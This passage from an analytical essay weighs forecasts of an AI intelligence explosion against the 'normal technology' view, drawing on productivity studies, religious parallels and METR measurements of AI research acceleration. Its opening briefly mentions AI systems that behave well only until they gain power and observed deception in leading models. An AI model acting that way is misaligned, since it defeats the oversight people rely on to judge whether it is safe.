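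A system that behaved well only until it had power would pass this sort of probation. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it. They may be right, but we can't predict from the history of electricity whether detection would keep up with deception.

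Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice follows from the same view. They favour resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, which they would build through early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, better defences against cyberattacks and more technical expertise in government. Someone who expects a single uncontrollable machine may instead want nonproliferation, which means letting only a few organisations have powerful AI, as with nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the necessary knowledge is already widespread, and that restricting AI to a few organisations would create single points of failure and concentrate power.

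Most of these measures would help whichever camp is right, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some would not. For example, releasing powerful models for anyone to download spreads power and helps defenders, but it could also make a dangerous AI impossible to contain if superintelligence is possible. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course. But governments might have little time to do so if AI improved as fast as its most worried observers expect.

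### The reply from the *AI 2027* camp

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying an official sepsis tool, and that the boldest users will set the pace. Doctors used ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything, and in one study 76 percent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions.

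That figure is hard to reconcile with an American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite in the newsletter guide. About 12 percent of the doctors surveyed said they had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two surveys may have counted different things. Either way, readers can't tell much about how far people depend on AI from a headline about how many of them "use AI."

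The AI Futures Project also disputes the lesson critics draw from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, it argues, so learning to drive doesn't have to take twenty years. The cars took that long because they learned much less than a person does from each example, and future AI may learn more. This is a good argument about how fast AI can learn, but a weaker one about how fast a company can check that its cars are safe. Fatal crashes are rare, so a company that wants to show its cars cause fewer of them still has to drive them an enormous distance, however quickly they learned.

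Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to play a gradually larger role in AI research, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there would be no such moment. It points out that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it", and argues that continuous progress can likewise be dangerously fast.

The two groups also disagree about risks that nobody can calculate. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, since there are no similar past events and no precise model. The AI Futures Project compares this attitude to one from the first days of March 2020, when some people extrapolated the spread of COVID-19 and others argued that very bad outcomes are usually unlikely. The comparison shows that a lack of precedent is no reason to feel safe, but it doesn't show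 that AI resembles COVID-19 more than it resembles the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, which the AI Futures Project itself mentions.

Another response, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude from this that AI is a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the AI Futures Project's reply misses their argument. It treats recursive self-improvement as the main point of disagreement, but their essay hardly discusses it. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that self-improvement wouldn't produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI are largely outside the AI itself, and a better technical design can't remove those. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

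### The premise on which they split

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk listing many points of agreement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Its co-authors include three people who wrote *AI 2027*. Even they consider AI a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", which the statement defines as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans. Until then, whenever AI takes over one part of research, the parts it can't do will hold the rest back. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if strong AGI arrived within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all.

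*AI 2027* argues that AI companies can probably reach strong AGI from their present methods, with progress accelerating sharply once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can create strong AGI inside a laboratory, because whether a system counts as AGI depends on its environment as well as on the system. They argue that a machine that could do almost any job would have to learn from doing real jobs in real organisations, and that this feedback would arrive slowly.

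The disagreement is over how much an AI can learn before people start using it. A laboratory can give it endless practice in programming or mathematics, but can't so easily reproduce the unwritten knowledge of a law firm. *AI 2027*, however, requires only that the laboratory teach its AI to do AI research well enough to invent better ways of learning the other jobs.

The camps agree about the period before strong AGI, so the slow economic change so far doesn't favour either. Both expected the world of early 2029 to look much like that of 2025. Neither would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of that year.

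According to Asterisk, they also agreed that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, the proofs of 2026 have already refuted this. The error was about capabilities, so it weakens the claim that laboratories will move slowly more than the claim that the economy will.

### A dispute about technology in general

Better knowledge of today's machines may not resolve such a disagreement. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), published three months before the two rival works, argued that the quarrel is largely philosophical. Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics make long-range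 forecasts of their own, with less dramatic results, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make useful ones.

Anyone who takes a side has to assume answers to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we would recognise it, how far ahead people can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation speeds up, advances steadily or stalls. Fisher and Severini hold that science can't prove the answers to any of them.

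Both camps have made poor forecasts by extrapolating from past trends. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration", and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, favours S-shaped curves. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to stabilise at about 72 percent. In the United States it has reached about 92 percent and is still rising. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he thinks new technologies keep starting steeper ones, so progress as a whole remains exponential.

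Narayanan and Kapoor don't fit neatly into either kind of scepticism. Like strong sceptics, they refuse to describe the world beyond a certain horizon, but they confidently expect AI to follow the pattern of electricity and computers. Their opponents think that pattern will fail once machines can do the inventing. Historical cases can't settle this, because people did the inventing in all of them. But Fisher and Severini go a little too far if they mean that evidence can't help. Researchers can measure whether innovation is speeding up in a particular place, even if they can't prove that the acceleration will continue.

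### What the economy looks like in 2026

In some respects AI has spread very quickly. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

The gap between using AI and producing more with it is also easiest to measure in programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

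| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180 percent rise in commits came with only a 30 percent rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that people still have to review code and prepare it for release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means each is a poor replacement for the other.

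Suppose, for illustration, that a stage of production depends equally on the work X that reaches it and the human effort H spent on it. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling X while H stays the same raises Y to only 1.21. Even an unlimited amount of X can't raise it above 1.26.

Consumers may be a further bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study doesn't show which, and it excludes software that companies write for their own use. Still, releases rose 30 percent within four years of the first popular coding tool, which is quick compared with electricity.

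Economists still disagree about whether AI has begun to raise productivity across the economy. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks it has. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, February 2026) reports his view that the United States was entering a "harvest phase". The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* gives his estimate that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the ten-year average, and notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. He explains the timing with a J-curve, in which firms' measured productivity first falls while they spend time and money learning to use a technology, and the benefits come later.

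His figure is for labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which can rise simply because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity also accounts for equipment, and it has hardly moved. According to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a version that also adjusts for how hard firms work their staff and machines grew by 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI.

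These figures don't rule out a later boom. Fortune (2026) reports that labour productivity also pulled ahead of total factor productivity from about mid-1996, before the full benefits of the internet had arrived.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, believes that AI is starting to raise productivity slightly, but in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) he calls the signs "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent together with the stock market boom. That increase comes from spending on AI and would occur even if AI never made anyone more productive.

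Furman told the Chinese news outlet Yicai, in Feng's *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (2026), that perhaps a tenth of firms had worked out how to gain a lot from AI. Most hadn't adopted it on any real scale, and some had become less productive because they had hired people to experiment with it. He expects annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent, not the 10 percent some in Silicon Valley hope for. An extra percentage point a year would be a large gain by historical standards, and is what one would expect from a normal technology.

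### Why laboratories could still move suddenly

None of this shows how fast AI research itself can go. An AI company invents the model, builds the tools around it and is among the first to use them, so its researchers can work with a new model without first persuading a hospital board or rebuilding a factory. The AI Futures Project adds that these companies face little regulation and know better than anyone how to use AI. One of them could double the speed of its research without visibly affecting national productivity.

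Narayanan and Kapoor say their main argument is "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because they think both the benefits and the dangers come mainly from using AI, not from developing it. They also give reasons for expecting invention itself to be slow, such as that researchers tend to herd around popular ideas, but these are separate and less developed.

The coding study gives a better reason for doubt. AI research also has stages, and if programming comes to take almost no time while people still have to choose the experiments and judge the results, research as a whole could speed up far less than programming does. But people limit the pace only as long as they have to do that work. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, while the agents that followed it also took on some of the later stages.

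A sudden advance in a laboratory could also matter before the technology spread. A company that lets an AI run its research is already using it for something important, even if no one outside the company can buy it. In *AI 2027*, the users who matter most are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces, and slow adoption in the rest of the economy would not hold them back. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. In the joint statement, they agree with their opponents that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it.

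## Whether the likeness to religion counts against the story

Critics who call the story a rapture often think they can reject it without settling how fast research can go or how slowly hospitals change, because they have heard the plot before and it has always proved false. This reasoning fails to separate three claims. The historical claim is that the ideas, and some of the people who hold them, have religious roots. The psychological claim is that people believe the story because they hope for rescue or fear death. The evidential claim is that the forecast is therefore probably false. Someone could accept the first two and still think the forecast is right.

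### What the two stories share

*Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008) defines millennialism as the expectation that this world will be destroyed and replaced by a perfect one, and that a redeemer will cast down the evil and raise up the righteous. James Hughes, a sociologist, was then a director of the World Transhumanist Association, whose members want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. He finds millennialism in Christianity and early Islam, and among Chinese peasants who followed rebels claiming to be the coming Buddha. He also finds it in revolutionary socialism and fascism, which did not depend on belief in God.

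The popular story of runaway AI has many of the same features. In it, a complete break with the past is coming soon. The machine is like a god, and in his Idle Words talk Ceglowski described it as all-powerful, all-knowing and either benevolent or the Devil, depending on how well its programmers did their job. There is also a version of heaven and hell. Kevin Kelly told Gilman that AI is supposed either to make us immortal or to kill us all, with "nothing in between", which Kelly found rather silly.

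Ceglowski counted four routes to immortality. The AI might invent medicine that keeps the body young, or scan the brain so that a person can live in a computer. It might rebuild the dead from recordings and other people's memories. And if we already live in a simulation, whoever runs it may have kept backups. Ceglowski also described a small group who understand what is coming, say that everyone must act now, and need money.

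The likeness to religion is not perfect. Oliver Krüger, who studies religion at the University of Fribourg, points out that Christian salvation depends on God's judgement of how a person has lived, while advocates of uploading offer immortality to everyone alive. Believers add that people would cause the singularity, that nobody knows how it will turn out, and that it involves no revenge on unbelievers. But one of them, the roboticist Hans Moravec, wrote that anyone who fails to keep up with the neighbours in the world of the machines "is likely to be eaten".

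Most of these features belong to the popular story, not the one about the laboratory. A forecast that AI will make AI research several times faster doesn't include a resurrection or a chosen few. Some people who worry about AI also see more than two possible outcomes. Gilman quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, but that estimate doesn't commit Amodei to expecting paradise otherwise.

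### Where the ideas came from

Robert Geraci, who teaches religious studies, did the most to develop the comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian belief about the end of the world: people feel alienated in this world, they long for a heavenly new one, and they expect purified bodies to live in it. He found all three in popular books on robotics. Geraci (2010) sets out the parallel in more detail in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. The ancient writers thought sin spoiled human life, while Moravec and Kurzweil blame a body that learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. Their new world is cyberspace, and their purified body is software. They believe evolution and the steady improvement of computers guarantee this outcome, much as the ancient writers believed God's plan guaranteed theirs.

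Kurzweil is open about the likeness to religion. Geraci notes that Kurzweil calls his own work a "spiritual quest" and writes of the need for a new religion.

Geraci compares the American books with Japan, where religion has shaped ideas about robots quite differently. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured things, and Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become a buddha. People can apparently regard robots as sacred without expecting them to end the world, so the apocalyptic plot comes partly from the culture of the people who tell it.

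Other scholars have traced the plot further back. David Noble, a historian of technology, argued in *The Religion of Technology* that the search for salvation through invention began in medieval Europe. Krüger emphasises a more recent predecessor, Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who thought that the universe was developing through matter, life and mind towards union with God at an "Omega Point". Kurzweil's history of the universe has similar stages and also ends with the whole cosmos thinking, though he doesn't say where he got the scheme.

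Gilman borrows from Eric Voegelin, a German-American political philosopher who accused Marxists and fascists of trying to "immanentize the eschaton". The eschaton is the end of history, when God delivers the final judgement, and to immanentize it is to try to bring it about in this world by human effort. After an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, Gilman wrote that Silicon Valley's optimists and doomers were both repeating this mistake without having read about it. His diagnosis fits people who believe they are building heaven, but it fits the doomers less well, because many of them want to prevent the end, whereas Voegelin's revolutionaries wanted to hasten it.

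The historical claim is well supported for Kurzweil and Moravec, but the support is strongest for parts of their story that aren't essential to a forecast of rapid takeoff, such as resurrection and a thinking universe. Bostrom avoids the word "singularity" partly because of its religious associations. Good liked to joke about a deus ex machina, but his argument about machines that design machines doesn't depend on Teilhard.

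Another problem with dismissing the story for its religious ancestry is that the same argument could count against the milder forecast that technology will go on slowly improving life. Krüger describes a long dispute over whether the modern belief in progress is a disguised form of Christianity. The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg thought the belief had arisen independently, but Joseph Priestley, the eighteenth-century chemist and minister, believed that progress was God's programme for humanity, as did most British and American philosophers of his day. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in a reference work on apocalyptic movements, suggests that the optimistic view of AI could count as postmillennialism, in which people build the perfect age themselves by gradual effort.

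Geraci doesn't claim that the likeness to religion counts against the story. He thinks the promises of Moravec and Kurzweil matter because they influence funding and public debate, "whether or not they are plausible".

### Hope, fear and the wish to be a hero

Krüger makes some shrewd suggestions about why the story appeals to people. Two centuries before Kurzweil, prophets of accelerating progress promised their followers that they would live to see the benefits, so nobody's efforts would be wasted. Krüger also thinks the singularity became more attractive to transhumanists when uploading began to look further away. They no longer had to explain how to copy a brain, because a superintelligence would work it out.

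Hughes focuses on how such hopes distort judgement. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) lists the four dangers he identified: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, passive fatalism, and the belief that only one's own group can save the world. Hughes put Yudkowsky's institute in the last category, arguing that its attempt to build a friendly superintelligence was magical thinking. Lanier worried more about fatalism. In *You Are Not a Gadget*, he argued that people who expect the Rapture soon may not care much about fixing this world, and that engineers who expect the singularity may likewise stop designing technology to serve people.

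As Cannon quotes him, Hughes thought that millennial habits of mind lead people to underestimate some catastrophes and overestimate others. He wanted to remove the "psycho-cultural baggage" so that people could properly assess the remaining risk, which he didn't assume would be zero. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports a psychological study in which apocalyptic beliefs predicted whether people wanted to prevent or ignore threats including climate change and AI. This is evidence about how people respond to danger, and it can't show that the danger is imaginary, since climate change is real.

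Fear of death also explains only some of the believers, because those who expect AI to kill everyone get no immortality from their belief. Ceglowski suspected that they get a sense of heroism instead. He complained of an industry "full of rich dudes who think they are Batman".

Disbelief can be comforting too. Someone who doesn't want to die in the next ten years, or who has spent twenty years learning a profession that a machine might take over, has a reason to find the believers ridiculous. Since both sides have motives, motives alone don't show which side is right.

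### The visitors in robes

Ceglowski's talk contains the best version of the claim that the likeness is evidence against the story. He imagines that people in funny robes come to your door and tell you that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". You could take the inside view and judge their arguments on their merits, and after an hour you might be completely convinced. On the outside view, you would judge the claim by how similar claims have fared. The visitors wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and all your experience suggests that they belong to a cult. Ceglowski thinks you should trust that experience.

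Ceglowski's reason is that clever people can produce convincing arguments for false conclusions. He cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who read several crackpot versions of ancient history when he was young and found each one persuasive. Because they contradicted one another, Alexander concluded that how persuasive he found an argument was a poor guide to whether it was true. Ceglowski was easily persuaded too. After listening to late-night radio programmes about UFOs, he sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, sure that he was about to be abducted.

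This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on religion. But people who can't trust themselves to judge Bostrom's arguments can't trust themselves to judge Ceglowski's either, so they have to decide whose track record to rely on.

Ceglowski also described how the belief affects people, who begin to multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities. Bostrom imagined so many future lives that, if one teardrop stood for all the joy in each life, the tears would fill the oceans every second for an unimaginably long time. By this reasoning, malaria and poverty hardly count. Ceglowski said that communist governments used the same argument when they asked people to put up with shortages until the world had been fixed. He thought some believers come to behave like the machine they fear, scheming for power and calling less effective people "NPCs", the background characters in a video game.

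*Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All* (Kahn, 2026) takes the same approach to more recent material. Kahn compares Elon Musk, who predicts that money won't matter in 2036, to a preacher promising the millennium. He also reads Bostrom's 2003 paper on whether we live in a computer simulation as the founding text of a religion, because it compares the people running the simulation to gods who might reward or punish us. But people can accept the simulation argument without accepting the intelligence explosion, and vice versa. Kahn also says there is no particular reason to believe Musk's date. If he is right, that is enough to reject it, and the comparison with preachers adds little.

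Much of Ceglowski's list concerns the harm that belief does, but true beliefs can also make people arrogant. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) mentions Leó Szilárd, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilárd's personality has no bearing on how much to spend on guarding nuclear material.

### How much a likeness proves

MIRI's main reply is that people's past mistakes are weak evidence about the outside world. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. MIRI agrees that seeming strange is evidence against a claim until one has heard the arguments, but holds that it should count for much less afterward. For example, medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and we can tell which one does only from the arguments and results.

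Singularity Utopia (2011) argues in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* that resembling religion doesn't make the story religious, just as being fast doesn't make a car a cheetah. The logic is sound, but the same post looks forward to living forever and travelling freely to any planet, which is unlikely to reduce suspicion of the author's motives.

Likeness to religion does count for something, and a calculation with invented figures shows how much. Suppose you give a forecast a 10 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. You then notice that it sounds apocalyptic. Suppose that 90 percent of false forecasts of enormous change sound like that, and so do 60 percent of true ones, because enormous change is alarming. The new odds are

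(1 × 0.6) to (9 × 0.9), or 1 to 13.5,

and the chance falls only from 10 percent to about 7.

Now suppose that what you notice instead is that the forecasters throw out anyone who doubts them, and that 50 percent of groups with false forecasts do this but only 5 percent of groups with true ones. The odds become

(1 × 0.05) to (9 × 0.5), or 1 to 90,

and the chance falls to about 1 percent. Urgency and godlike power are weak evidence against the AI story because they follow from what it predicts. If a superintelligence really were coming, people who knew about it would sound urgent. The robes and the speaking in unison are much stronger evidence against Ceglowski's visitors, since an approaching UFO would not require either.

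His examples of odd behaviour in Silicon Valley are closer to the robes, but they are anecdotes about some believers. MIRI could name others who don't behave that way, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. Horgan, who was the token sceptic at a "Singularity Summit" in 2008, found the gathering cultish. But he also told the audience that science had made little or no headway against cancer or schizophrenia, and that nobody knew how brains produce minds. Those objections are equally strong whether or not the gathering was cultish.

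Ceglowski's own historical examples also give reason not to rely too much on appearances. Isaac Newton and other alchemists hoped to turn base metals into gold. They had the wrong methods and no idea how long it would take, but physicists have since done it, although the gold is radioactive. The same physics produced a metal that can destroy a city when two handfuls of it are brought together quickly enough. Anyone who described such a weapon in 1900 would have sounded like a prophet of doom.

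In 1945, before the first test of the bomb, physicists asked whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. Although the idea was apocalyptic, they took it seriously and calculated whether burning nitrogen could sustain itself, and they found a satisfactory margin of safety. Ceglowski observes that they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody understands intelligence that well, so no similar calculation can show whether a takeoff will happen.

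### What to compare it with

Anyone who takes the outside view has to choose a reference class, the group of earlier cases to compare with the new one. The forecast of an intelligence explosion belongs to several, and they lead to different conclusions.

| Earlier cases | What happened | What they suggest about an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecies that the world is about to end or become perfect | All have failed so far | It almost certainly won't happen |
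| Dates for human-level AI | Since the 1940s, forecasters have usually put it about twenty years away | Nobody should trust the date |
| Technologies such as electricity | Large effects, spread over decades | Change will be important but slow |
| The arrival of animal minds, human minds, farming and industry | Each changed the course of history | It would be rare, but such things happen |
| Fears about the atomic bomb | The atmosphere didn't burn, but the weapon worked | Someone should check the details |

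Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before, gives a rough figure for the prophecies. If 200 have failed and none has come true, the next has a 1 in 202 chance of coming true. MIRI prefers Hanson's comparison of AI with farming and industry, but this is less encouraging for believers than it looks. Farming and industry both arrived within roughly the last 12,000 years, or about one such change every 600 decades. Someone who starts counting in 1700 finds one change in about thirty decades, a rate twenty times as high. MIRI accepts that we should start out doubting that we live at a turning point, so the case for this one has to come from evidence about AI.

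People can look back only on prophecies of extinction that failed, because nobody would have survived one that came true. An unbroken record of failure is therefore less reassuring than it would be for prophecies of paradise.

AI companies also differ from religious prophets in that they are trying to build what they predict. The Millerites, Americans who expected Christ to return in 1844, could only wait for him. Trying to build something doesn't prove it possible, as the alchemists showed, but it lets other people check the progress. In 2016 Ceglowski called the fear of AI "string theory for programmers", because nobody could test it by experiment, and MIRI admitted that testing predictions about advanced AI was a huge problem. Researchers can now experiment on general-purpose models, though still not on a superintelligence.

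Critics who put the forecast in the same class as the Millerites' therefore assume what they set out to prove, that it is more like a prophecy than an engineering plan. They would have to look at the engineering to prove that.

### Motives and dates

The comparison with religion is more useful as a guide to what needs checking, and the first thing to check is dates. Kelly told Gilman that a singularity is visible only in retrospect. Language was one, he said, but nobody at the time announced that it was about to reorganise society. He expects the AI singularity to always be "about to happen", because every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before growth takes off.

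He is right about exponential curves. If something doubles every year, each year adds as much as all the years before it put together. A graph that ends in 1990 has the same shape as one that ends in 2026, so a steep graph is no evidence that anything special is about to happen. But his remark doesn't apply to hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. A forecaster who says that the next doubling will take six months and the one after that three months can be proved wrong within a year.

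Prophets who give dates usually allow some room for error. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), one of the best-selling books about the Rapture, Hal Lindsey calculated that the events of the last days could take place within "40 years or so" of Israel's founding in 1948. That pointed to about 1988 but set no firm deadline.

Some AI forecasts do better than Lindsey's. Kurzweil's prediction that a machine will do everything a human can by 2029 is specific enough to be proved wrong, and soon. His singularity of 2045 is much vaguer, and Altman's announcement that we are already in the singularity can't be proved wrong, because he meant so little by the word. Kokotajlo moved his best guess for AGI from 2028 to around 2030, as an honest forecaster should when the evidence changes. But if he keeps postponing the date by a year every year, he will deserve the same treatment as Lindsey.

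The comparison also gives readers a reason to check a forecast most carefully where it matches the forecaster's hopes. In 1999 Kurzweil expected people to have merged with their machines by 2099. In 2005 he brought the change forward to 2045, when he would be 97. Faster progress in computing might justify the new date, or he might have wanted to live to see it. His age is a good reason to check his calculations, but it can't show whether they are wrong.

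## Whether AI is now speeding up its own development

Defenders of the laboratory story predict that work done by AI systems will accelerate AI progress. Critics such as Thorstad expect progress to depend on the money, chips and staff that companies put into it, with each gain requiring more than the last. Companies have increased their spending so quickly that fast progress would fit both predictions. The predictions differ only on whether progress will speed up by more than the extra spending can explain.

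The evidence that AI progress has sped up is now fairly good, but the evidence about the cause is much weaker, and a lot of it is secret.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person, so METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives models the same tasks. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year.

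Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that rises exponentially, and the length of the jobs AI can complete is a good candidate. Unlike most test scores, it has a natural unit, since an eight-hour job is twice as long as a four-hour job no matter who designs the test.

But a job that takes twice as long may not need twice the intelligence. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If its time horizon is 27 hours, it has a 97.5 percent chance of getting through each hour. Raising that chance to 98.7 percent doubles the horizon to 54 hours. This improvement could be described as a doubling of ability or as a gain of about one percentage point in hourly reliability.

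METR's usual calculation assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. On that assumption, every doubling of the horizon is an equal step in ability, so exponential growth in the horizon is only linear growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take thirty, so it was much easier for AI to go from three minutes to thirty than from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The near-constant difficulty between two and thirty minutes can't explain the horizon's growth since March 2025, when it was already about an hour.

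The trend is also more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

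AI can also pass a test without doing the job well. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

An intelligence explosion needs the doubling time to keep falling, because a constant doubling time means steady exponential growth. The doubling time has fallen at least once. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. The change to 3.6 months is a large acceleration, but a single change can't show whether the doubling time will fall again.

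### How well models predict text

Another measure comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of a text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. If p is the probability that the model gave to whatever actually came next, then

loss = the average of −ln p.

A model that always gave the right continuation a one-in-four chance would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, which is e^loss. This model's perplexity would be 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely continuations.

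In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

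This break is striking, but it comes from one company and less than a year of data, and it may have an ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, a backlog of human work reached the models together, and the company could then quickly use computing power it couldn't use before. This wouldn't require any help from AI. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely true, only that others should rule it out first.

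Loss also doesn't measure everything a model can do. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at METR are trying to explain the opposite pattern this year, in which OpenAI's loss breaks with its past trend but two indexes of capability do not. They hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text.

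### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the cause comes from METR's visit to Anthropic between August and October 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

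Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

METR guessed that AI itself causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

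Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what METR's estimate would mean for Anthropic's researchers. (Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the secret parts.) Models improve through bigger training runs as well as better methods. If AI has doubled the overall pace by finding better methods, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast, and Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If those matter equally, then

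speed of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

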